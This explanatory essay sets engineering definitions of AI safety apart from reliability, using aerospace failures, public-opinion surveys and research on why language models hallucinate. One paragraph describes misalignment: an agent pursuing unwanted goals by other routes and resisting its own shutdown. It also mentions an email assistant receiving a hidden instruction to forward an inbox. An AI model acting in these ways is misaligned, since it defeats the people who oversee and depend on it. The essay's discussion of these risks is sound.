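# What "AI safety" means, and how it differs from AI reliability

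## How engineers separate safety from reliability

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. People disagree about how much the term covers, and in everyday speech a "safe" AI often means one that gives right answers. Engineers call that reliability. To them, a system is reliable when it dependably does its required task under stated conditions, and safe when the risk of harm from it is acceptably low. The distinction is older than modern AI. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, the MIT aeronautics professor recounts that aerospace engineers created a discipline called system safety in the 1950s for the intercontinental missiles the United States was then building.

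### The AI systems in question

Most public talk about AI now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, building an answer piece by piece. The calculation depends on adjustable values, often billions of them, which are set through training rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on scores for its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text.

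Programmers don't write rules for how a language model answers a question about a drug, so an engineer can't find a line of code that produced a wrong dose. When a model presents a false statement as fact, people call the statement a hallucination.

An agent is an AI model that people give tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, and leave to carry out a task over many steps. An agent may delete a file or pay the wrong account by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake is only text on a screen until a person acts on it.

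Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark might consist of 1,000 medical questions with an answer key, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Accuracy is one part of reliability. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on similar questions, but weaker evidence that it will do well on the questions customers ask.

### Reliability and risk

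In her textbook on accidents in complex systems, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. The requirements matter because without them nothing can count as a failure. The conditions matter too. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say the brakes failed, because they did what they were designed to do.

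For parts that fail at random, a short formula gives the probability:

R(t) = e^(-λt)

Here R(t) is the chance that a part still works after time t. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* describes it as the fraction of units surviving to that time. The Greek letter λ (lambda) is the failure rate, and e is about 2.718. The formula means that the surviving share shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If a batch of pumps has a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours of running, about 90 percent of them still work after 1,000 hours. After another 1,000 hours, about 90 percent of those still work, which is 82 percent of the original batch. The pumps last 10,000 hours on average, but only 37 percent last that long, and half have failed by about 6,900 hours.

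The formula assumes that λ never changes, so a pump that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its statistics handbook that this exponential curve is the only one with a constant failure rate. The formula suits the middle of a component's life, after factory defects have shown up and before wear sets in. It suits software badly. Software doesn't wear out, and Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls it pure design, so all its errors are design errors. For a system that answers questions, hours in service matter less than which questions it receives, and a more natural measure of reliability is the share of requests it handles as required.

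Safety engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose one medicine gives a patient a 1-in-100 chance of losing a day to illness, and another gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000 days. The expected loss is 0.01 days from the first medicine and 0.1 days from the second, so the second carries ten times the risk even though its harm is rarer.

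Multiplication cannot settle what counts as unacceptable. People might tolerate a given risk from a cancer drug and refuse it from a cough sweet.

### Two pharmacy assistants

Suppose a pharmacy chain tests two AI assistants, each of which receives 1,000 questions a day. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 995 right. Four of its five errors are harmless, such as a wrong closing time, but the other is a dangerous dose. Assistant B answers 950 questions, all correctly, and passes the other 50, all about doses, to a pharmacist.

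If the job is to answer customers' questions, A is the more reliable assistant, because it succeeds 99.5 percent of the time and B succeeds 95 percent of the time. But B is safer, because A gives out one dangerous dose a day, about 365 a year, and B gives out none. A better score would not necessarily make A safer. If its developers removed the four harmless errors, its score would rise to 99.9 percent, but just as many customers would receive a dangerous dose.

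Safety depends as much on where a system is used as on the errors it makes. *The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety*, from the AI Research Center, gives the example of a summarising tool that is accurate on 97 percent of test documents. That rate is acceptable for a student sorting reading notes, but may not be for an administrator who relies on the tool to interpret a binding policy, especially without the original document to hand.

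B's safety depends on the pharmacist. A pharmacist who gets one dose question in 1,000 wrong would make an error about every 20 days at this workload. If nobody is on duty at night, customers with urgent questions have to wait until morning, which can also be dangerous. Safety is therefore a property of the software, staff and opening hours together, and it makes limited sense to ask whether the software is safe by itself.

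Reliability is always relative to requirements, so B loses on reliability only because of how its job is described. If the job were "answer correctly or pass the question on", B would score 100 percent. Leveson addresses this by separating requirements, which come from a system's purpose, from constraints, which limit how the system may achieve that purpose. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and it must do so without poisoning its neighbours. If it produces them on schedule for years while leaking toxic material, it is reliable but unsafe. Writing every constraint into the requirements would make a perfectly reliable plant safe, but only if the designers had thought of every hazard in advance and written each one down correctly.

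Systems can also be safe without being reliable. A railway signal that turns red whenever its power fails will delay many trains but cause no collisions. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. Leveson gives the example of operators who depart from the written procedure. They are unreliable by definition, but they sometimes prevent an accident because the procedure was wrong for the situation. At Three Mile Island, the site of the worst accident at an American nuclear power station, operators contributed to the accident by following the instructions from their training. Managers tend to praise departures that turn out well and punish those that turn out badly, which is a poor way to learn whether the procedure was safe.

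Safety and reliability sometimes conflict, so that improving one reduces the other. A stronger pressure tank will go longer between failures, but when it does burst, the pressure inside may be higher and the damage worse. The most effective protections against the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon also make it less likely to detonate when its owners want it to. Assistant B involves a mild form of this tradeoff, since the pharmacy gives up 50 automatic answers a day and pays for a pharmacist's time.

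### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example of a loss without a broken part is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Its controllers expected to lose the signal as the spacecraft turned to enter the atmosphere and to regain it after the landing, but they never heard from it again.

The lander was to descend on a parachute, unfold three legs, drop free and slow itself with rocket engines. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or their thrust could tip the lander over, so the flight software was to cut them as soon as one sensor registered contact. But the sensors tended to produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this from tests, but it was not in the software requirements.

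In the most likely sequence of events, the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt set off a false signal in at least one sensor. The program read each sensor 100 times a second and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, so it stored the false signal as a touchdown. It could not yet shut down the engines at this height. When the lander's radar registered an altitude of 40 metres, the shutdown function became active. No instruction had cleared the stored result, so the engines stopped. The lander, already falling at about 13 metres a second, hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of the 2.4 its designers had planned for.

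This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, could not exclude six other plausible failures, including a rough landing site and a loss of control. The evidence for the early shutdown comes from ground tests, in which most of the false signals lasted long enough for the software to accept them. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board writes that it has "little doubt" about the probable cause.

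Leveson classifies the loss as a component interaction accident. The sensors gave their normal signals and the software responded as its requirements specified, so neither failed in the engineering sense, but their interaction destroyed the spacecraft. Better sensors of the same design would not have prevented the loss, and neither would a spare computer, because it would have run the same program.

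The board criticized the software more strongly, writing that the part meant to ignore early touchdown signals "was not properly implemented", which sounds like an ordinary failure. Whether it was one depends on which document counts as the specification. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited using the sensor data until the craft was close to the ground, but that requirement never reached the separate document from which the programmers worked. The software met the programmers' requirements but not the lander's, so "every part worked as specified" is slightly oversimplified. Leveson's larger point still holds, because checking the software against its own document would have found nothing wrong.

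Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts at the laboratory had listed a premature touchdown signal among the things that could go wrong during the descent. But the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them.

Backup equipment is the standard way to make hardware more reliable, but it has a poor record against design errors of this kind. When Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, it carried two guidance computers, one as a spare for the other. Both received the same unexpected input and shut themselves down, which, as Leveson notes, is what their designers had intended. The rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. A spare protects against a random fault in one unit, but not against a design mistake that both units share. A second copy of a language model that checks the first copy's answers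 has the same limitation.

### Definitions written for AI

NIST carried this separation into its guidance on AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. The other five are secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. NIST is now revising the framework.

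NIST's definitions come mostly from international standards. A reliable system can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. A system is valid when objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. To make systems safe, NIST recommends realistic testing, monitoring during use, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. The definition of reliability has no counterpart to that last item, because stopping a system does not help it finish its task.

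NIST ties safety and reliability together more closely than Leveson does. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and treats them as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, whereas Leveson insists that safety neither implies reliability nor requires it. These positions are compatible because trustworthiness is broader than safety. A pharmacy assistant that passed every question to the pharmacist would give out no dangerous doses, but pharmacies would have no reason to install it. NIST also advises people who measure reliability to consider that some failures do more harm than others, a difference that assistant A's 99.5 percent score does not reflect.

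In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Ibrahim Habli (2024), a safety engineer at the University of York, proposes defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This is the traditional engineering definition of safety with AI added at the end, and Habli explains each term. The definition includes "use" because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. "Harm" traditionally meant physical damage. Habli would extend it to discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy, though people in the field still argue about this. "Unacceptable" raises the question of who has to accept the risk, and Habli wants the people exposed to it, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Since freedom from risk is almost never certain, developers should set out their evidence and assumptions in a structured argument, known as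 a safety case, that outsiders can examine.

Habli also explains why the older methods are hard to apply to AI. An analyst normally begins with a list of hazards. For a system that reads traffic signs, one hazard is that it misreads a "slow down" sign in fog, and the analyst can estimate how often this will happen and how bad the result would be. A general-purpose language model has no such stated purpose, and its developers often avoid giving it one, so the analyst has no natural place to start the list. The specification that developers build from also usually differs from what people want the system to do, and a trained model is too opaque for anyone to trace how it produced an output. The Mars Polar Lander's specification had a similar gap, but investigators could read the program and find the missing instruction.

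Some AI systems raise two concerns that older engineering seldom faced. The first is that a machine may pursue a goal. When one route is blocked, an agent with a goal and a set of tools can try others, including routes its developers never considered. If its goal differs from what people wanted, which is called misalignment, greater competence can make the outcome worse. The second concern is that people may be unable to correct the machine. Fail-safe designs and off switches assume that the equipment does nothing to prevent its own shutdown. That assumption was fair for pumps, tanks and landing legs, but it is less secure for an agent that can act on the computers that run it, and for which being switched off is an obstacle to finishing its task.

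## What people have in mind when they call an AI safe or unsafe

Most people who use AI have never read an engineer's definition of safety. They call a system safe for at least seven different reasons:

- It gives correct information. A parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a toddler can have, and the answer is right.
- It avoids harmful or offensive content. Somebody requests jokes about an ethnic group, and the chatbot declines.
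- It suits children. A homework helper explains the Second World War to a ten-year-old without graphic descriptions of the killing.
- It protects personal data. A nurse pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot to shorten them, and nobody outside the hospital ever sees the notes.
- It resists hackers. An email assistant opens a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the inbox stays where it is.
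- It doesn't damage jobs or society. A call centre brings in a chatbot and keeps its staff.
- It stays under human control. An office manager sees an agent deleting the wrong files and presses stop, and the agent stops.

Giving correct information is close to what engineers call accuracy, resisting hackers is security, and staying under human control is oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system is doing, correct it and stop it. A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. A camera network that recognises every face, keeps out hackers and obeys its operators is still unsafe to somebody who fears surveillance. People can also disagree about a single answer. If a chatbot correctly explains which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, one reader may see a useful warning where another sees instructions for making the gas.

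People also use "safe" to describe anything from a single answer to AI development as a whole. An answer is safe if somebody can act on it without coming to harm. A product is safe if that holds for everyone who uses it, including careless users. Assistant A, the pharmacy chatbot that gives out one dangerous dose a day, is an unsafe product even though it produces hundreds of safe answers. When people call a company safe, they tend to mean that it tests its systems before release and protects its customers' data, which nobody can check by reading an answer. Some people also ask whether it is safe to build machines more capable than their makers, and they can consistently consider today's chatbot safe while thinking the race to build its successors is dangerous.

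Researchers who study public opinion also draw the boundary in different places. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of attitudes in Germany and the United States, treats safety as a reason to moderate a system's output, and counts privacy breaches and unauthorised use of intellectual property among the concerns. The questionnaire in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a group of questions headed "Effectiveness of AI Safety Testing". These cover what an engineer would class as reliability, security, safety and misuse: whether testing can eliminate flaws, keep out hackers, protect people from harm, prevent harmful uses, prevent false statements and prevent unexpected outcomes.

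### Asking people in their own words

No known study asks the public what they mean by "AI safety", though a few come close. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), for example, contains a questionnaire with an open question about what characteristics would make an AI system "trustworthy", which is a broader quality than safety.

*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (Thinks Insight & Strategy, 2024), a report on focus groups commissioned by the British government, comes closest to a direct answer. Assurance here means checking a system and telling people the result. Thirty-five people from around the UK each took part in two online discussions, a week apart. None had heard the term "AI assurance", but they quickly understood safety checks because they could compare them with car testing. They assumed that somebody would test the technology in a controlled setting, to make sure it worked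 and was safe, before the public got it.

These participants were most concerned about physical or psychological harm. When the researchers asked what worried them, they talked about "something going wrong", such as a system sharing incorrect information or making a wrong decision, and people getting hurt as a result. One man imagined a doctor's surgery using AI: "It's quite alarming, being given the wrong diagnosis for example." He treated the error and the harm as a single event, which may be why everyday speech doesn't separate reliability from safety. In medicine and transport, the settings that worried participants most, a wrong answer can be enough to injure somebody.

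Context also affected how much checking people wanted. They were content to unlock a phone with facial recognition without knowing how it had been tested. But even a description of the tests didn't settle their concerns about self-driving cars, and many wanted to see other people use the cars first. Most participants gave little thought to bias, apart from some from ethnic minorities and some who felt confident about how AI works. With only 35 people, the groups can show that some people think this way, but not how many do. The moderators also brought up safety themselves, as one of several topics the government wanted to hear about.

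A larger study that didn't use the word, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries. An earlier research project had asked these people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe the traits it should have and the content they didn't want to see. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and every other value came up in less than a quarter.

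When people are free to ask for anything, they most often ask for a truthful system, but they disagree about what truthfulness involves. Some respondents wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Respondents disagreed more openly about guardrails, the built-in limits on what a system will say or do. Some asked for them, while others objected to them as "censorship". Some customers will therefore think a chatbot is worse after its developer adds a filter to make it safer.

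These answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what first came to people's minds. The respondents were English-speaking online workers. Two researchers independently sorted the same tenth of the answers into categories, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is only moderate, so the 49 percent is more an interpretation of the answers than a count.

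### What people expect to go wrong

The most detailed evidence on how people think about AI failures comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They started from 12 types of failure that earlier research had drawn from news reports of real incidents:

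- hallucination
- failures of common sense
- failures of safety guardrails
- failure to follow the norms of a situation
- problematic collection or use of data
- poor-quality data
- lack of openness about what a model can do
- undisclosed or unwelcome use
- malicious use
- improper use
- unanticipated use
- contested use

The team wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, two for each type. Many were lightly fictionalised versions of real incidents. In one scenario, somebody looks for fun places to visit and Waso gives an address with a real person's name, email address and phone number. In another, an author wants a story with child characters and Waso refuses. The researchers count that refusal as a failure of the safety guardrails, although a filter that blocks too much is very safe in the narrow sense that it never produces anything offensive.

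Each participant read one scenario. About half read only the beginning, in which a person turns to Waso for some purpose, and then described something that might go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong. Both groups then described a possible consequence and rated how likely it was. There were 24 scenarios in two versions, and about 20 people answered each one.

Of the answers to a question about what might go wrong, 26.7 percent mentioned hallucination and 27.8 percent mentioned other poor output, such as a long-winded reply. Few mentioned malicious use or data collection by developers, although both are common in reported incidents. People mostly thought of failures they could see on the screen. Some didn't mention even these when answering an earlier question about what generative AI can do. Of those answers, 54.8 percent contained nothing negative, and one participant wrote that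 AI is "non biased and fact based".

The survey's design probably explains some of the participants' silence about malicious use. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, most scenarios put the reader in the position of Waso's user, and few people imagine themselves as the villain. When a scenario did describe misuse or careless use, participants generally thought it more likely than other kinds of failure, even though those other kinds came to mind more readily. Everyone who read about pupils having Waso write their essays called it very likely. Only one person said the same of a scenario in which Waso responds to a request for a summary with "This paper is not a paper is not a paper."

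Two of the scenarios show how much the setting matters. In the first, someone preparing a trivia night asks Waso for a list of African countries that start with K, and Waso replies that there are none, overlooking Kenya. In the second, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a recipe without nuts, and Waso suggests one that includes a cereal containing nuts, with no warning. The researchers class both as failures of common sense. Participants foresaw bodily injury from the recipe, but from the trivia answer they foresaw wasted time, the spread of a false belief and a loss of trust in the tool.

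Participants predicted much the same harms whether or not they had read about Waso's mistake. The allergy alone made them think of injury. One participant wrote that they had used AI for recipes before but wouldn't for this guest, because "It could be life and death." This is sound safety reasoning, and it supports Habli's decision to include "use" in the definition of AI safety.

Four specialists from a group of eight checked each scenario, and at least two of the four disagreed with the team's explanation for the trivia failure. The researchers discussed the disagreement and kept their classification, but a reader could reasonably call the answer about Kenya a hallucination. The finding about context doesn't depend on the label, since a false statement about geography and an unsafe recipe are both wrong answers to simple questions.

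The sample is a more serious limit because it overrepresents people who use AI. Of the participants, 93 percent already used generative AI, and 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. The team recruited through a website for paid survey-takers, with an advertisement that mentioned generative AI. Regular users see more wrong answers than other people do, so they may be quicker to mention them. The few non-users were more inclined to bring up companies' use of data for training, which one called "the theft of intellectual properties".

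The survey also can't show how people think about an AI system's goals. None of the 12 types of failure or 24 scenarios involves a system that pursues something its makers didn't want. Waso writes text and makes pictures on request. It has no tools and no long task, and nobody needs to switch it off. Participants who never mentioned loss of control may have been untroubled by it, or they may have been answering a question that didn't raise it, such as one about a recipe.

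### Fears and priorities in opinion polls

Polls about AI in general leave more room for such worries. Three recent ones are useful here, and they differ in method.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published results from a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling firm YouGov conducted in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Participants rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms that concerned them personally. In a separate poll, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April and asked each to rate 10 outcomes drawn at random from 15. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, polled 1,928 adults in late 2025. Its associate director described the results in the opinion article *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025).

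None of the three was designed to measure the everyday senses of "safe", but the two American polls have results relevant to most of them. The questions differ, so the percentages can't be ranked against each other.

| Sense of "safe" | Nearest result |
|---|---|
| Gives correct information | 45% trust AI "not much" or "not at all" to provide accurate information (YouGov) |
| Avoids harmful content | 74% would hold the developer legally responsible, alone or with the user, for content that encourages self-harm (YouGov) |
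| Suits children | 52% want government to play more than a minimal role in child safety (Anthropic) |
| Protects personal data | 81% are very or somewhat concerned about the erosion of privacy (YouGov) |
| Resists hackers | No direct result |
| Does not damage jobs or society | 64% worry about job losses (Anthropic) |
| Stays under human control | 80% are very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decisions (YouGov) |

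Wrong answers get much less attention in these polls than in the Carnegie Mellon survey. YouGov's list of 15 outcomes includes deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and political propaganda, both ways for people to deceive each other, but not chatbots that are simply mistaken. YouGov covers accuracy in a separate question about trust, on which the public splits almost evenly. In Anthropic's poll, 52 percent worried about misinformation, which could mean either deliberate deception or mistakes. A poll can only measure fears that are on its list or that respondents read into it.

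The ranking of people's fears also depends on the questionnaire. Job loss came first in Anthropic's results, ahead of people becoming unable to think for themselves, at 56 percent. In YouGov's, ranked by the share of people who were "very concerned", job loss came eleventh out of 15, at 45 percent, while deepfakes came first, at 63 percent. The two polls offered different alternatives and used different scales, and one of them asked about personal worry. These differences are a more likely explanation than a drop in Americans' worry about work over the winter. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on public attitudes and warns that results depend heavily on how questions are framed, who is sampled and when.

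Anthropic reports that Americans were generally more concerned about misuse than about misalignment, naming criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". That fits the ordinary idea that danger comes from people. But "going rogue" suggests a robot from a film, and milder wording gets a stronger response, with 80 percent concerned about a decline of human oversight. The milder wording is too broad, however. It covers both a bank that lets software reject loan applications and an agent that resists shutdown, so respondents give the same answer whether they are angry about the loan or afraid of the agent.

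In a YouGov poll, 45 percent of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 38 percent were not very or not at all concerned. The question didn't specify how this would happen, so the answers don't show whether people feared a system with its own goals or a war fought with AI weapons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined Americans' reasons for rejecting a public statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of the people who disagreed and explained why, 8.8 percent said that AI would be under our control, though a safety researcher would want to know how they could be sure of that.

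Pollsters who use the word "safe" tend to get large majorities. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 89 percent agreed that AI products should stay off the market "until they are proved to be safe", even at the cost of delay. People find it easier to agree with a statement than to dispute it, which can inflate such figures. But the preference for caution looks real, because only 38 percent of the same respondents accepted that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules, and Parker reports that 82 percent supported mandatory safety testing.

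The 89 percent agree on the principle, but they may disagree about what counts as proof. One of them may have been thinking of a medical chatbot that gives correct doses and another of an app that won't flirt with a child, and they would want different tests. "Safety" was just as vague for Anthropic's respondents, who chose from a list of steps that would help AI develop in humanity's interest. "Prioritize safety over growth" was in the top three for 44 percent, second only to holding companies legally liable for harm, at 47 percent. Twenty-seven percent chose slowing development for the sake of safety, so many people who want safety first evidently don't think that means everyone should slow down.

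People use "dangerous" as loosely as "safe". Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that 41 percent of more than 2,000 UK adults believe AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. These are two separate opinions, since someone might think AI is dangerous in weapons but harmless in a library catalogue.

A contributor to *What is your best estimate for the fraction of the public*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares "safety" with slogans such as "democracy", which people support while picturing different things. The contributor offers no data, but the comparison describes the problem with these polls well. They can show that people want caution and distrust the industry, but not which of the seven senses of "safety" a person had in mind. Only 15 percent of Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies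 to decide how the technology develops. Anthropic has a stake in the answers, but it published this unflattering figure itself, which is some reassurance about the poll.

The term "AI" is a second source of confusion. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) asked people to define it and found four recurring ideas: something that mimics human intelligence, something humans make and program, a form of computation, and a sentient, autonomous being. Someone who thinks of AI as computation will probably judge its safety by whether its results are right, while someone who thinks of it as an autonomous being has more reason to ask what it wants. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* makes a similar point about two American polls from 2025. In an Ipsos poll, 42 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41 percent thought the reverse, while in a Pew poll,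 50 percent were concerned and 10 percent were excited.

### "Trustworthy" and "reliable" cars

If people attach such different meanings to these words, a label might change how they judge a product. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this. The choice between "trustworthy" and "reliable" came from a dispute in philosophy. Some philosophers argue that trust makes sense only towards someone capable of goodwill, which a machine lacks, and that people should ask only whether a machine is reliable.

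Half of the experiment's 478 participants read guidelines for "trustworthy" AI, and the other half read guidelines for "reliable" AI. All then judged three short stories about AI that assists a driver and rated how far they agreed with eight statements about such technology. Dorsch and Deroy had predicted that people who read about trustworthy AI would blame the system less when things went wrong.

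The label made almost no difference. On a five-point scale, the average rating of how blameworthy the AI was was 3.50 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group. The groups were nearly as close in their ratings of the AI's accountability, their confidence in driving with it and their confidence in learning to use it. This can't prove that the label had no effect, but for all four ratings, the differences compatible with the data are smaller than a fifth of a point.

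Two of the eight statements did get more agreement from the "trustworthy" group, namely that learning to use the technology would be easy and that such technologies "care about our well-being". The ease-of-use result is weak. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect, was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Eight independent tests at that cut-off carry about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). The usual correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006. The p-value for ease of use is above that stricter cut-off, but the p-value for caring, 0.003, is below it.

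Dorsch and Deroy suggest a simple explanation for even the stronger result. The guidelines said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants who called the system caring may have been repeating what they had just read. Thinking that the system cared about them also didn't make people more willing to use it. The researchers conclude that manufacturers and lawmakers would lose nothing by saying "reliable" when that is what they mean. They didn't test "safe". Buyers could respond differently to that word because they already know it from car seats and crash tests.

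## How AI systems give wrong answers and how reliability is measured

A language model can produce a false statement even when every part of it works as intended, because training pushes it towards likely text, and likely text can be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that false statements first arise from the statistics of learning from text, and persist because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

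### From likely text to a false statement

Suppose somebody asks a model for the birthday of a little-known mathematician. The training text contains many sentences about birthdays, so the model has learned that a day and a month follow "her birthday is". Einstein's birthday appears often in that text, and the model gives the right date nearly all the probability. The mathematician's may have appeared once, in an obituary, or never, so the model has no basis for favouring one date over another. It spreads the probability across many dates, and the software picks one. The reader gets a complete, grammatical sentence that is almost certainly false.

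In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Mistakes like this would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true. To prove it, Kalai and colleagues compare two jobs. One is producing a statement. The other is sorting finished statements into valid and invalid ones, on a test where half are valid and half are errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because a program can accept the statements to which the model gives a high enough probability and reject the rest. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would therefore also have to be a good sorter. Apart from two correction terms that are usually small, the result is:

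error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which make good spelling easy to tell from bad. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model sorting correct dates from incorrect ones can do no better than a coin toss, which is wrong 50 percent of the time. The formula then gives an error rate near 100 percent for producing those birthdays. That is about right, since a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

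For facts without a pattern, the share that appear exactly once in the training text is a rough minimum for the model's error rate. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appeared.

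Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But the first stage of training aims to model how people write, and such a program would do that very poorly.

A model may also give a wrong answer because it repeats a falsehood from its training text or is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, for example, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. A later DeepSeek model that spelled the word out before answering got it right, so developers can fix some kinds of error without adding facts.

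### Why guessing pays

After the first stage of training, developers could train a model to admit ignorance. But they also want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood.

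Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 20 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses none, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 200 points and makes about 800 false statements, which don't affect its score.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the instructions would state openly. The test designer picks a confidence threshold, t, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

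p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The 20 percent guess now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, so the model does better to abstain. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it is still worth giving.

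Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, which is much greater in a recipe for a guest with a nut allergy than in a trivia quiz. A benchmark's designers can't know who will use a model or for what, so Kalai and colleagues settle for an explicit, though somewhat arbitrary, threshold.

The argument is based on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks. It shows why a model trained to maximise its scores on such benchmarks should guess, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing the scoring causes.

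### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models have no search tools. They are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

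One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. From these four categories the company calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so "guessing rate" is a fair name for it. The name is slightly loose because a wrong answer counts the same whether the model had low or high confidence in it.

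In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed guessing rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The last figure, 59 percent, is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it does not mean 59 wrong answers in every 100. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answers 58 of every 100 questions correctly. Its 11 percent applies to the other 42, so it gives about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

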